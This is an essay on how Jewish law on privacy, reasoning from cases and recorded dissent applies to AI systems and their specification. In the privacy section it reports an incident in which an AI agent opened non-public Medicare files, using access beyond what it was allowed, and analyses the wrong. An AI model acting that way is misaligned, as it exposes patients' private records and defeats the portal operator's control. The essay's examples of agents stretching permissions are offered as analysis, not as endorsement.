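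Two other sources fit the insurer's conduct more closely. The eighteenth-century commentary *Or ha-Ḥayyim* warns against passing on even innocent information to someone who might turn part of it into something defamatory. Maimonides describes the talebearer as a person who loads himself up with reports before carrying them from one person to another. In both sources, harmless details can become harmful when someone collects them, though neither is about statistical inference.

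### Training on personal data

Developers train models on huge collections of text and images, some of which contain personal information. One objection is that the developers are taking something that belongs to other people. Rabbi Ḥayyim Shabbetai of Salonika held that reading someone's letter without permission is "borrowing without consent", which Jewish law treats as theft. Some later writers extend this to all private information. Bleich and Nahum Rakover, a scholar of Jewish law, disagree because Shabbetai was discussing use of the letter itself, not the information in it.

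Developers often answer that users agreed to the terms. Jewish law generally holds people to contracts they sign, even if they did not understand them, because otherwise, the Rashba explained, anyone could escape his obligations by claiming ignorance. But Ziring cites a suggestion in *Knesset ha-Gedolah*, a later commentary, that people might be excused from a detail they did not understand, though not from a contract's basic obligations. A user who uploads photographs to a storage service has accepted that the company will store them. A line in the fine print is much weaker evidence that the user agreed to let the company train a facial recognition system on them, and friends who appear in the photographs have not agreed to anything.

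Ziring also applies Isserles's distinction between having a window and staring through it. Even if users have allowed a company to collect their data, the company must not use it in ways that invade their privacy. The distinction is useful for AI training, since a company could keep messages to run its service without using them to train a model that might later repeat a private address to a stranger.

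### Whether a machine's looking injures anyone

Most of these laws assume a human observer. Ziring thinks Gershom's ban probably does not apply when software processes letters and nobody reads them. The speech laws also fit software poorly if their purpose is to improve the character of people who speak and listen.

Ziring finds more support in the harm the laws are meant to prevent. An algorithm can deny someone a loan because of his messages even if no employee sees them. The Hebrew word for a talebearer is also related to *rokhel*, a peddler, and the Jerusalem Talmud compares someone who carries gossip around to a peddler with his goods. Companies that trade in personal data literally peddle information. He admits that using the comparison to forbid such trade would be a radically new application.

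His test for damage by looking is whether people would have limited their behavior if they had known about the data collection. Many users would not change anything because of targeted advertising, but they might write more carefully if their messages affected their credit. The test follows Kanievsky's reasoning that the loss comes from having to change how one lives. Its weakness is that it depends on how sensitive people are to surveillance. People who are used to it may no longer change their behavior, although they have lost just as much privacy.

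Whether a machine's looking is harmful depends on where the information can go, even if no human has seen it yet. Nobody builds a wall to stop a neighbor's ox from seeing over a low fence, because the ox cannot tell anyone what it saw. A fall sensor, for example, can be equally harmless if it calls for help and immediately deletes the image. A machine that stores the image is more like a window with nobody standing at it, since a person may look later, or another program may use the image to make a decision about its subject. The law of the courtyard already treats that exposure as an injury.

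### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Some versions of Gershom's ban forbid opening a letter, so opening the files would be the offense even if no one read them. Other versions forbid reading the letter, and would cover what the agent did only if processing by software counts as reading.

Rabbi Yaakov Hagiz, in a seventeenth-century responsum quoted in Jewish Action, ruled that reading another person's letter is talebearing even if the reader tells nobody, because it makes no difference whether a spy reveals the secret to others or to himself. A reader therefore cannot defend himself by saying that the information went no further, but Hagiz was describing a person who learns something. Damage by looking is a stronger basis for objecting if the files held medical or financial records.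 Patients who fear that software may open their files could tell their doctors less, just as a man who fears being watched stops using his yard.

Weak security on the portal would not be much of a defense. A man with an established right to his window may not stare through it, so someone who happens to find a gap in the portal's security has even less excuse to look. The Rashba's exception applies only if a court or similar authority approved the search.

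After such an incident, the agent's activity log may contain copies of the files it opened, so employees could read what only the machine has accessed so far. The people responsible for the agent should look at no more than they need to establish what happened, tell the portal's operator, and delete the copies once investigators no longer need them. Telling the operator is not lashon hara, because the operator can then close the gap and warn anyone affected.

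### Duties without a right

Nevins writes that Jewish law may not include a "right to privacy", but that it certainly bans talebearing and injuring people by shaming them. He is too cautious about the right, because under the law of the courtyard a neighbor can take the other owner to court and force him to pay for half a wall. That neighbor has something very close to a right to privacy, at least in his own home.

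Outside that case, the law mostly sets out what people must not do. This helps when surveillance is secret, because someone who opens a patient's file breaks a duty even if the patient never learns of it and so cannot invoke a right. A duty can also remain in force despite consent. Ḥayyim Yosef David Azulai held that when two neighbors open facing windows at the same time, neither can sue the other, yet the arrangement is still forbidden.

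People may also have duties to protect their own privacy. *Internet, Privacy, and Progressive Halakhah* observes that the internet has added a kind of intrusion that people bring on themselves by publishing so much about their lives. Such a duty is fair for someone deciding whether to post a photograph, but less fair for a patient whose health insurer requires him to use an online portal.

A duty protects people less well when the intruder doesn't accept it. Jewschool's *Does Judaism Have a Position On Privacy?* reports a suggestion that Judaism is not built to recognize corporations as moral agents. A rabbi can still address the engineers and managers who decide what data to collect. If Shabbetai was right that reading private letters is a form of theft, the Noahide ban on stealing might forbid non-Jews to do it as well.

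None of this lets the patient find out what a company holds about him or make it delete the file. A modern privacy statute can let him do both, and a halakhic authority could recognize the statute under the principle that the law of the kingdom is law. The company would then have a religious as well as a civil duty to answer his request.

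## How Jewish law reasons from cases, and what that offers for specifying AI behavior

Jewish law usually starts from specific cases rather than general definitions. Its rules on agency come from discussions of an elephant carrying food, its rules on damages from an ox that gores, and its rules on privacy from a wall between two yards. Rabbis have applied these rules to new facts ever since. A behavior specification for an AI system must also guide decisions in situations its writers did not foresee. Some legal scholars therefore think developers can learn from how lawyers reason.

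### From a case to a rule and back

The Mishnah usually states a law by describing a case. According to Abraham's *Dispute and Truth*, the rabbis of the Talmud assumed that such a case stood for a general principle. When its details caused difficulties, they often answered with an *okimta*, an explanation that the case involved particular circumstances.

For example, a husband divorces his wife by placing a written bill of divorce in her hand. He may also put it in her courtyard, which acquires things for her, or give it to her slave, whom the law treats as her courtyard. But a courtyard can receive the document only if it stays in one place and is under guard with her knowledge, and a slave walks around. The Talmud resolves this by explaining that the slave in this case was tied up and asleep. Abraham argues that this okimta leaves the principle intact. Every slave counts as his mistress's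 courtyard, but only a bound and sleeping one also meets the other conditions for receiving the document.

Decisors may not all treat an okimta this way. A listener told Abraham (2010), in *Lecture dated 24 Nisan 5777*, that Maimonides often follows the plain wording of the Mishnah even where the Talmud offers an okimta, while the Rosh and the eleventh-century codifier Isaac Alfasi follow the okimta. If he is right, the same okimta can narrow the law for one decisor but not for another.

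Later scholars also look for a definition that covers all the cases, but often fail to find one. The Talmud discusses dozens of valid and invalid ways to "place" a bill of divorce in a woman's hand. The *Ketzot ha-Ḥoshen*, a commentary from around 1800, considers defining this as a transfer of ownership. But a bill is valid even if the husband writes it on material from which nobody may benefit, and some authorities hold that nobody can transfer such material. Physical delivery fails as a definition too, because the husband can leave the bill in his own yard and transfer the yard to his wife. Rabbi Yaakov Yisrael Kanievsky worked through many of these cases, and his definition became almost as complicated as the cases themselves.

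Abraham concludes that the sages ruled by trained judgment, without a complete definition in mind. He compares legal rules to the rules of grammar. A native speaker doesn't need grammar rules, but a student uses them to organize what he has learned and revises them when they conflict with an example.

### The Talmud's warning about general rules

The Talmud warns against inferring from general rules, even rules that list their exceptions (Kiddushin 34a). The Mishnah exempts women from positive commandments that depend on time, yet women must eat matzah on Passover. Another rule allows people to use any food except water and salt to extend the distance they may walk on the Sabbath, but mushrooms, which the Mishnah does not list as an exception, do not qualify either.

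Rules for choosing between earlier authorities have the same weakness. The sages Abaye and Rava disagree throughout the Talmud, and the law is supposed to follow Rava in all but six cases, but Maimonides sides with Abaye in some other cases too. Abraham infers that a decisor should rely on the rule only when he has no better basis for a decision.

Sometimes the Talmud formulates a general rule, but applying it depends on the details of each case. One discussion asks whether a man who lives in someone else's property without the owner's knowledge owes rent. The rabbis restate this as a question about anyone who benefits while the other person loses nothing. To apply that formulation, later authorities had to ask whether the property was for rent, whether the squatter would otherwise have paid for lodging, and whether the arrangement saved him an expense.

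Abraham likens a student of the Talmud to a neural network, which learns from many examples with correct answers instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The comparison describes well how expertise develops, but it leaves out the arguments that the Talmud records alongside its cases. Abraham himself points out that examples alone allow more than one continuation. A student given 3, 5 and 7 could continue with 9, if the rule is odd numbers, or with 11, if it is primes. Reasons can help show which continuation the teacher meant.

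### The ox on the victim's premises

Rabbis often extend a ruling to new facts by an *a fortiori* argument (*kal va-ḥomer*), which holds that if a strict law applies in a mild case, it surely applies in a more serious one. Bava Kamma 2:5 records a dispute over how far such an argument can go. The rabbis already know what an owner pays in three related cases, and they disagree about what he pays when an ox with no record of goring gores on the victim's premises.

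| | In public | On the victim's premises |
|---|---|---|
| Tooth and foot | Nothing | Full damage |
| Horn | Half the damage | ? |

Rabbi Tarfon holds in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 5* that the owner of an animal that gores on the victim's premises pays for the full damage. He points out that for eating and trampling, the owner pays nothing in a public place but pays in full on the victim's premises, so the law is stricter there. Since the owner already pays half for goring in a public place, he argues, the owner should surely pay in full for goring on the victim's premises.

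The Sages reply with the principle of *dayyo* ("it is enough"), which holds that a law derived from another case may not go beyond the law in that case. Since the owner pays half the damages for goring in public, the argument can establish only half damages for goring on the injured party's premises.

In the text that Avi Sion reproduces, Tarfon then says that he is inferring the rule for horn (goring) from foot (trampling), not from horn. In public, the owner pays half the damage for goring and nothing for trampling, so goring is more serious. On the premises, trampling costs the full damage, so goring must cost at least as much. This seems to avoid the Sages' objection, since the source now carries full payment, but they give the same answer as before. A likely reason is that Tarfon still needs the half payment in public to show that goring is more serious. The law follows the Sages.

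The Talmud connects dayyo with the punishment of Miriam for speaking against Moses (Bava Kamma 25a). God says that if her father had spat in her face, she would have been in shame for seven days. An offense against God might seem to deserve fourteen, but Miriam stays outside the camp for only seven.

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) illustrates a formal logic of obligations with an a fortiori argument that a man may not marry his daughter. But the Talmud also limits such arguments by not letting a court punish someone based on one alone (Makkot 5b).

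### Matrix abduction

A fortiori arguments can go wrong even when they seem obvious. In *Session on Sparks of Derash Logic*, Abraham describes a Belgian law that he says banned two-liter bottles of wine but permitted three-liter ones. The law was meant to stop workers from spending a whole week's wages on wine, and they could not afford the larger bottle.

In *The Logical Hermeneutic Principles as the Cornerstones of Non-Deductive Inferences* (2009), Abraham and the computer scientists Gabbay and Schild set out to formalize how Jewish law reasons from cases. In their method, matrix abduction, they put the known rulings in a table with one empty cell, try each possible entry, and keep the one that makes the whole table simplest to explain.

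The main example is a discussion in Kiddushin 5a about whether a wedding canopy can create a betrothal, the legal bond that comes before full marriage. In the table, 1 means that an act achieves a result and 0 means that it does not.

| | Betrothal | Marriage | Redeeming tithes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Canopy | ? | 1 | 0 |

Rav Huna argues only from betrothal and marriage. The empty cell records whether the canopy can effect betrothal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If it is 1, a single hidden factor, such as strength, explains both columns. Money has one unit of strength and the canopy has two, while betrothal needs one and marriage needs two. If it is 0, money works only for betrothal and the canopy works only for marriage. Explaining that takes two separate factors, so 1 is the simpler answer.

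The Talmud then objects that money can redeem tithes and the canopy cannot. Each act now achieves something the other does not, so explaining the table takes two factors whichever number goes in the cell. The two answers tie, and the cell stays empty. This is a good account of a Talmudic objection, which shows that an argument has not proved its conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false.

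To break the tie, the Talmud adds sexual intercourse, which creates both betrothal and marriage. Unlike money, intercourse can also complete a levirate marriage to a dead brother's widow, but it can't redeem tithes as money can. Neither power is therefore likely to explain why both money and intercourse create a betrothal. They probably share some other feature, which the canopy may have too. The paper compares this with watching a chair fall and wondering whether its legs are the cause. A ball also falls but has no legs, which suggests that the cause is something both objects have, namely mass.

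When the number of factors does not decide the matter, the authors draw the table as a diagram and compare how many points it has, whether the points are all connected, and how often a path through them changes direction. An entry wins only if all the advantages are on its side. Abraham reports that each measure settled a different type of combined argument. On one large table, the method did not give the expected result until the team discovered a zero entered by mistake. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the method would predict an unfamiliar ruling, because the authors knew the Talmud's conclusions in advance.

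The case of the ox is harder for the method. If an owner owed nothing for goring on the injured party's premises, the law would be stricter there than in public for trampling but more lenient for goring, and one factor could not easily explain both differences. Requiring either half or full payment avoids this problem. In one version of Abraham's analysis the two amounts tie, and the Sages choose the smaller, which has the same effect as dayyo.

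But a comparison of the two kinds of damage favors Tarfon. If goring on the injured party's premises requires full payment, goring is at least as serious as trampling everywhere. If it requires only half, goring is more serious in public but less serious on the premises. Abraham leaves the question open because the Talmud has too few similar cases to test the possible explanations. A program designed only to find the simplest pattern might therefore select Tarfon's ruling over the accepted law.

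The method also requires human judgment. Abraham (2019), in *Between Midrash and Logic*, explains that several sets of hidden factors may fit a table equally well. These sets make the same predictions, but a factor in one may have an obvious meaning, such as benefit, while a factor in another may have none. He adds that the algorithm imitates human inference and can make the same mistakes.

### Principles, ratings and cases

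*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers currently specify AI behavior. They write a list of standards, and people or other AI systems evaluate a model's outputs against it during training. Some models can also consult the standards before they answer. The paper objects that private companies write most of these standards, often with little public scrutiny.

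Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write to a former girlfriend who has blocked his number. A written principle such as "respect other people's wishes" leaves open whether he may write to her about returning her passport. If the developer relies on ratings, people pick the better of two possible replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. The ratings may not record why that reply was better. A case library would contain earlier decisions, such as one that allowed a short message about belongings through a mutual friend and one that refused to help someone get around a block.

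Nicholas Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares AI models with judges. Both draw on patterns in earlier material, whether precedents or training data. Several answers may fit those patterns equally well, so choosing between them requires some further basis. Caputo pairs Constitutional AI with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges interpret the law in light of the principles behind it. He pairs case-based methods with Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy, which lets people agree on a result without agreeing on a theory.

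Kolt and colleagues distinguish three uses of law in AI. A system could follow legal rules, adapt legal methods of interpretation, or use legal concepts as a model for trust and cooperation. They regard obeying the law as the minimum for good behavior and think AI systems cannot yet make the difficult value judgments that reasoning from precedent requires.

Most of what halakhah could offer a general-purpose AI system is in its methods of interpretation. The paper's case for following the content of law depends on the legitimacy of democratic institutions, and Jewish law does not have that kind of authority over the general public.

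### What halakhic practice would add

Caputo's article is about precedent in common-law countries. The suggestions below are inferences from the Talmudic material, not proposals from his article or the paper on legal alignment.

A case library would be more useful if it recorded the reason for each decision and the closest case that was decided differently. In the example of the blocked number, the message about belongings might be acceptable because it gives the woman something she needs and does not ask her to reply. Without that reason, a model could learn that any message is acceptable if it goes through a friend, and help the man send a plea for another chance.

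Specification writers could use an okimta to keep a principle separate from the circumstances that make an example work. Suppose a specification contains a case in which a model tells a nurse the highest safe dose of a painkiller. A reviewer objects that anybody can claim to be a nurse. The developer could explain that the case takes place in a hospital's own system, where the employer has checked who the users are. The principle that medical staff should get the information they need still stands, and the model is less likely to learn to answer anyone who claims to be a nurse.

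Dayyo would limit how far an AI agent can stretch a permission. Suppose an office lets its agent pay a new supplier up to $500 without asking. Paying a supplier the office has used for ten years is less risky, so the agent may surely do that too. But the earlier case only supports paying the old supplier up to $500, not $5,000.

The same principle would be dangerous if developers applied it to precautions. Suppose an agent may edit files freely in a test system but must ask the user before deleting one. In the live system, it needs an administrator's approval even to edit a file, and the specification has no rule for deleting one. These rules follow the same pattern as the payments for the ox. By the Sages' reasoning, the agent would only have to ask the user before deleting a live file. By Tarfon's, it would need the administrator's approval, which is plainly the better answer. Dayyo protects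 the owner of the ox from a payment that nobody has proved he owes, but with an AI agent, the people who most need protection are those its mistakes would hurt. Developers should therefore apply the limit to what the agent may do, not to the safeguards around it.

Developers also have to choose what an AI does when no case settles a question. Abraham, like Lifshutz, presumes that an act is permitted. He contrasts this with a remark he heard attributed to the Klausenburger Rebbe, a Hasidic leader, who would not cut bread on the Sabbath unless the *Shulḥan Arukh* said he could. Abraham's rule suits a chatbot answering ordinary questions, but the Rebbe's is safer for an agent about to do something irreversible.

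The limit on punishment is also useful for specifying how AI agents should act. An agent that infers from similar cases that a customer is committing fraud could refer the account to an employee, but it should not close the account on that inference alone.

Developers should be able to use later cases to revise earlier ones without erasing them. If a decision proves too broad, they can add the case that exposed the problem and explain the difference, as the authorities did with the squatter. A model trained only on the corrected rule would not learn what went wrong.

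### Weaknesses of the comparison

Precedents conflict, and the choice of analogy can decide the result. An owner's liability for damage by AI, for example, depends on whether a rabbi compares the AI to a pit or to an animal. An AI system with thousands of cases could find support for almost any answer, including the one its user wants to hear. Developers could check for this by giving the system the same request several times with different selections of relevant cases. If its answer keeps changing, the cases are not constraining it much. Rabbis can also choose convenient analogies, but their colleagues can challenge them in print, and communities have ways of deciding whose ruling to follow.

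A system of precedents can also become closed to moral criticism. In *Systematicity and Normative Closure in Lithuanian Talmudism*, Brafman describes an argument about a Talmudic statement that women should not read the Torah in the synagogue because of the "honor of the congregation". Feminist critics object that this treats a woman's ability as an embarrassment to men. Some traditionalists reply that the phrase is a technical term unrelated to honor in the ordinary sense, so no one should take offense. They keep the legal categories consistent by treating the moral objection as irrelevant.

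Legal reasoning must exclude some considerations. Drawing on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Brafman explains that a rule cannot guide people who reopen every argument for and against it each time it applies. Brafman also finds evidence in the work of Rabbi Shimon Shkop (1860–1939) that systematic legal reasoning need not shut out other considerations. AI developers face the same trade-off. If users complain that a model's decision was cruel, its consistency with ten earlier decisions is a reason to review those decisions, but the model should not abandon its standards whenever a user calls them unfair.

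In defending trained judgment, Abraham argues that people must sometimes break a rule even when no other rule permits it. He cites the Talmud's praise of the biblical Yael for "a transgression for its own sake". A society can question such a person afterward and decide whether she was right, but a developer who sees a model break its rules may be unable to tell good judgment from a malfunction. By then, many copies of the model may have done the same thing. This is a strong reason to keep some firm rules alongside the cases, even if the rules are imperfect.

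Experiments are needed to determine whether cases work better than principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites work by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang that evaluates how people and language models use precedents to make decisions. Caputo has since begun collaborating with researchers at the University of Washington who are developing this approach, so he has some stake in its success.

A developer could test the halakhic additions by training one copy of a model on written principles, a second on decided cases with their reasons, and a third on the same cases without the reasons. The copies would need similar amounts of training, and people who wrote none of the material should judge their answers to new requests. If the second copy did no better than the third, developers would have little reason to imitate the Talmud's practice of recording the arguments.

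## Recorded dissent and the authority to decide

Jewish law records disagreements as well as cases. A recorded dispute between authorities is called a *mahloket*, and the Mishnah opens with one. Rabbi Eliezer lets people recite the evening Shema, a declaration of faith, during the first third of the night. The other sages allow it until midnight, and Rabban Gamliel until dawn. *Untranslating Maḥloqet* (2025), a study of the term, compares this with a traffic code in which the signal to stop is red according to one senator, green according to the majority party and orange according to another senator. Drivers could not use such a code, but Jews could live by the Mishnah because the rabbis had rules for choosing between views and for what the losing side could do afterward.

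### Why the losing view stays on record

In Mishnah Eduyot 1:5, the rabbis ask why anyone records an individual's opinion when the law follows the majority. They answer that a later court may find the opinion acceptable and rely on it. In the Posen Library translation, *Mishnah Eduyyot*, a court can overturn another court's ruling only if it is greater in both wisdom and number. In 1:6, Rabbi Judah gives the opposite reason for recording the opinion. If someone claims to have received a different tradition, people can tell him that he heard a particular sage's rejected opinion.

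The majority's reason for recording a rejected view allows a later court to adopt it, while Rabbi Judah's reason rules it out permanently. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6* notes the irony that Rabbi Judah's view of minority opinions is itself a minority opinion. The Tosefta reverses the speakers. *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 6* takes Rabbi Judah to be discussing views that no court ever followed. On that reading, both reasons can be valid, because a later court could still revive a view that an earlier court had adopted.

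The rabbis also explain that they kept rejected opinions of Hillel and Shammai to teach later generations not to insist on their own views, since even these two did not (1:4).

Rabbis can also rely on a minority view in an emergency. Two scholars who got drunk at a wedding missed the time for the evening Shema. Rabbi Joshua ben Levi let them rely on Rabbi Shimon, who accepted a recitation between dawn and sunrise (Berakhot 9a). Judah the Patriarch, who edited the Mishnah, once followed Rabbi Eliezer in a case of ritual purity. When he remembered that most sages disagreed, he said that people could rely on Eliezer in an emergency (Niddah 9b). The Talmud objects that no emergency could justify this if the law had already been settled against Eliezer, and concludes that nobody had yet decided the question. So in an emergency a rabbi may follow a minority view while a question is open, but may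 not reverse a settled ruling. Later authorities disagree about whether this applies to biblical prohibitions, where doubt normally calls for strictness.

### Two true views and one law

According to the Talmud (Eruvin 13b), the schools of Hillel and Shammai argued for three years over whose opinions were the law. A heavenly voice then declared that "these and these are the words of the living God", but that the law follows the school of Hillel. The rabbis explained that Hillel's school was preferred because its followers were humble, studied the other school's opinions as well as their own, and even stated the other school's first.

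Scholars disagree about whether contradictory rulings can both be correct. According to *Untranslating Maḥloqet*, Hanina Ben-Menahem and David Kraemer think the rabbis accepted several right answers, while Christine Hayes thinks they looked for one but tolerated more than one in practice. The article focuses more on what recorded disputes did for the community. The schools of Hillel and Shammai disagreed about whom certain widows could marry and which objects were pure. If they had applied their rulings strictly, they could not have married into each other's families or used each other's dishes. The Mishnah (Yevamot 1:4) reports that they continued to do both. The community at Qumran, by contrast, separated from other Jews over food purity and the calendar.

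### The oven of Akhnai

The most famous story about majority rule (Bava Metzia 59b) concerns an oven made of rings with sand between them. Rabbi Eliezer declared it ritually pure, but his colleagues ruled it impure. Lamm and Kirschenbaum retell what followed in *Freedom and Constraint in the Jewish Judicial Process* (1979). When his arguments failed, Eliezer called on a carob tree to prove him right, and it moved a hundred cubits. Then a brook flowed backward. His colleagues answered that such things prove nothing. A heavenly voice then announced that the law always agrees with Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua replied with Deuteronomy's words about the Torah, "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah explained that God gave the Torah at Sinai and that the majority now decides. The prophet Elijah later reported that God had laughed and said, "My children have defeated Me."

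Lamm and Kirschenbaum cite two defenses of majority rule. *Sefer ha-Ḥinnukh*, a medieval book on the commandments, argues that when two sides are about equally wise, the larger one is more likely to be right. Nissim Gerondi, a fourteenth-century rabbi in Barcelona, thought that Eliezer's colleagues knew he was closer to the truth but still had to follow their own reasoning, because God had given each generation's sages the power to decide. On a similar principle, Moses Isserles let later authorities overturn any ruling in the codes if they were convinced it was wrong, as long as they did not set aside a law of the Talmud.

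The first defense works only if the judges think independently. If each of three judges is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. Three copies of one AI model make many of the same mistakes, so a vote among them improves accuracy much less.

Lamm and Kirschenbaum treat the story as the main source for the view that Jewish law allows more than one valid answer. They also mention the legal scholar Izhak Englard, who doubts that anyone can draw a general theory of law from the story. Its ending suggests that the majority wronged Eliezer, although it had the power to rule on the oven. His colleagues excommunicate him, and Rabban Gamliel later dies after Eliezer prays in his distress. The Talmud tells the story in its discussion of hurtful words.

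### What a dissenter may say and do

The law is harshest toward the "rebellious elder", a qualified scholar whose view the high court has rejected. Under Mishnah Sanhedrin 11:2, translated in Posen Library's *One Who Rebels against the Sanhedrin*, he may go home and teach what he taught before, but he faces the death penalty if he gives a practical ruling against the court. According to the Talmud, as translated on Sefaria, he is liable if he acts on his own ruling or instructs others who then act on it. A student who gives such a ruling is exempt, because students should not issue rulings at all. Maimonides adds that the court may not spare the elder by waiving its honor, because disputes would then multiply.

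Akavia ben Mehalalel refused to retract four of his opinions even when his colleagues offered to make him head of the court. He said he would rather be called a fool all his life than be wicked before God for an hour. By one account they excommunicated him, though Rabbi Judah denied it. Before he died, Akavia told his son to give up the four opinions. He explained that he had held out because he had heard them from a majority, just as his opponents had heard theirs, but that his son had heard them only from one man.

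Rabbi Joshua has to act against his own judgment. He thinks Rabban Gamliel has started a month on the wrong day, which would put Yom Kippur on the wrong day too. In *Mishnayos Rosh Hashanah Perek 2 Mishnah 9*, Gamliel orders him to appear with his staff and money on the day that Joshua considers Yom Kippur. Rabbi Akiva finds Joshua in distress and argues from Scripture that whatever Gamliel did in setting the month is valid, and Joshua goes. In Sefaria's *Impeaching Rabban Gamliel*, the story ends with Gamliel kissing him on the head and calling him "my teacher and my student", his teacher in wisdom and his student in accepting the decision.

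Authorities disagree about how far this duty to obey extends. The rabbis read Deuteronomy 17:11 as a command to obey the judges even if they say that left is right. According to Lamm and Kirschenbaum, most authorities apply this to a citizen who sincerely believes that the judges are wrong but is himself mistaken. A minority would have citizens obey even when the court really is wrong, because chaos would be worse.

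The opening of tractate Horayot counts against that minority. Sefaria's translation of *Mishnah Horayot* describes a court that mistakenly permits something the Torah forbids. An ordinary person who relies on the ruling does not have to bring an atonement offering. But a judge who knew that the court had erred, or a student qualified to rule, must bring one if he follows the ruling, because he was not really relying on the court. Such offerings are for unwitting sins, so the Talmud (Horayot 2b) explains that his mistake was thinking he had to obey the sages even when they were wrong. My Jewish Learning's *Horayot 2* adds that most of the rabbis held the ordinary person liable as well.

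Horayot is compatible with the law of the elder, because a scholar can respect a court's permission without using it, whereas the elder acts against the ruling or leads others to do so. Joshua's case is harder, because Gamliel ordered him to do something he considered a grave sin. Akiva argued that it would not be a sin, because the court's proclamation determines the day of a festival. A court has no such power over food, so a forbidden fat remains forbidden even if the court permits it by mistake.

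A dissenter may keep arguing but must not lead others in defying the court. He should comply where the court's decision itself settles the matter, but he cannot use its ruling as an excuse to do what he knows is forbidden.

A judge's dissent can also change the status of a decision. If he tells his colleagues "You are mistaken", they have not made a full ruling, and the court does not bring the offering for a communal error. A court that abolishes an entire commandment, for example by ruling that the Torah has no Sabbath, has not made a full ruling either, because its error is plain ignorance. Lamm and Kirschenbaum describe a judge who suspects fraud but has no grounds to disqualify the witnesses. He may not rule on their testimony, and must either dismiss the suit or leave it to a judge who can decide with a clear conscience.

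### Keeping rejected options

AI developers could record dissent for both reasons given in Eduyot. For example, a company might be deciding whether its mental health chatbot should call an ambulance on its own when a user seems suicidal. Seven of nine reviewers vote no, because the chatbot often misjudges people and nobody would check its judgment before it called. The other two argue that some users cannot call for help themselves.

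If the company records only the result, its staff may apply the ban two years later in a clinic where a nurse reads every alert. The majority's reason does not hold there, and a record of the dissent would show the staff which alternative to reconsider. The record would also serve Rabbi Judah's purpose, because a new employee who proposes automatic calls for home users could see that the reviewers had already rejected the idea and why.

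The company should be careful about training the model on this record, because the model might apply the dissenters' argument in the wrong conversation, or a user might quote it to get around the rule. Eduyot allows only a stronger court to overturn a ruling. The company should similarly require a review at least as thorough as the first before anyone changes the rule. It should also decide in advance who can declare an emergency, because users who want a chatbot to suspend a rule will often claim an urgent need. It was Rabbi Joshua ben Levi who let the drunk scholars rely on Rabbi Shimon.

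### Showing users a real dispute

In Eruvin, the heavenly voice endorses both schools but still names the one to follow. A chatbot can do the same. Suppose a 46-year-old woman asks when to start a cancer screening, and one medical body recommends 45 while another recommends 50. The chatbot should give both ages with the reasons for each, and explain which guideline applies where she lives. That way she learns that doctors disagree and still knows which guideline to follow.

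Atkins, who suggested countering flattery with a "Talmudic AI" that argues the other side, also raised the possibility of a "Torah values AI", according to Jewish Insider. It would have debate and humility built into the way it talks to users. Following the school of Hillel, the chatbot could show humility by presenting the opposing side's case first, in terms that side's supporters would accept.

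Most disputes in the Talmud are between people who held the views they defended. A counterargument that a chatbot produces on request is closer to a test that Rav set for candidates to the high court. They had to be able to prove from Scripture that creeping creatures are pure, although the Torah explicitly declares them impure. The exercise showed a candidate's skill without changing the law. A chatbot should make clear whether experts really disagree or whether it is arguing the other side as an exercise, so that it doesn't make settled questions look open.

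### Letting a system object

Suppose an airline's AI agent schedules maintenance, and a manager tells it to inspect an engine every 600 flights instead of every 500. The agent finds that the manufacturer's manual seems to forbid this. Under the rule for the elder, it may tell the manager and record its objection, but it must not ground the aircraft or tell the airline's other AI agents to ignore the new interval. Following Horayot, it could decline to enter the change and leave that to a person, as the judge who suspects fraud leaves the case to someone else. It should certainly refuse to sign off on an inspection that never took place.

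If the manager had only changed how the airline numbers its engines, the agent should have complied even if it thought the new system was worse. A numbering system, like a calendar, works only if everyone uses the same one.

The objection also needs some effect. The airline could require an engineer to answer it before the new interval takes effect, just as a judge's protest keeps a ruling from being complete. But if every objection stops work until somebody answers, the agent has a veto, and little difference remains between speaking and acting. If the agent handles 2,000 changes a day and objects to 5% of them, a clerk who spends six minutes on each objection needs ten hours a day. It would be more practical to require an answer only for changes that could endanger lives.

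The comparison with Horayot is limited because the Mishnah concerns a qualified scholar who knows that the court is wrong, whereas an AI agent may be confident because its copy of the manual is out of date or because someone has given it a forged page. When there is such doubt, declining to act is usually safer, but not if the agent is halfway through switching a hospital to its backup generator. The agent also has no obligations under Jewish law, so the manager who receives a sound warning is responsible for ignoring it.

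All this depends on someone reading the objections. Moshe Koppel, whose Dicta project uses AI to analyze religious texts, has more confidence in the tradition. By Kalman's account, Koppel considers Judaism's habit of dissent and refinement the key to its response to AI, and trusts rabbis to reach considered judgments as they always have. Kalman's complaint that writers on Judaism and AI seldom read one another counts against this confidence. He also credits the survival of Jewish ethics to generations of determined leaders rather than to any perfect method. Kalman has the stronger argument, because dissent refines a view only when someone answers it, and even Eliezer's colleagues debated him before they cast him out.

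### Who is entitled to decide

Recorded dispute has also served to exclude people. Rabbi Judah wanted names attached to rejected opinions so that nobody could revive them. Maimonides went further. According to *Untranslating Maḥloqet*, he thought law exists to make very different people behave alike, so that they can live together, and that disagreement defeats this purpose. He claimed that the Mishnah's editor had recorded disputes to end them.

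The recorded views came mostly from rabbis, nearly all of them men, who already agreed on the basic law. A developer could similarly record every argument among its own staff without recording what its users think.

The rabbis' authority also depended on public acceptance. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Horayot.1.5*, Rabbi Simeon ben Lakish discusses a court whose instruction most of the public did not accept. According to the notes, such an instruction is not a valid ruling. Rabban Gamliel lost his position after he publicly humiliated Joshua again, this time over whether the evening prayer is obligatory. In the translation from Har Zion Temple, those present asked, "How long will Rabban Gamliel continue afflicting him?" and recalled the incident over Yom Kippur. The blogger Ezra Brand writes that they replaced him with the eighteen-year-old Elazar ben Azariah.

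Users cannot remove the head of an AI company in this way. They can switch to a competitor, but buying a product does not make its manufacturer a moral authority. Caputo warns in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that decision-makers may act against the wishes of the public they affect. Kalman adds that governments, large corporations and a few powerful individuals will make the most important decisions about AI, and that they do not usually ask rabbis for guidance.

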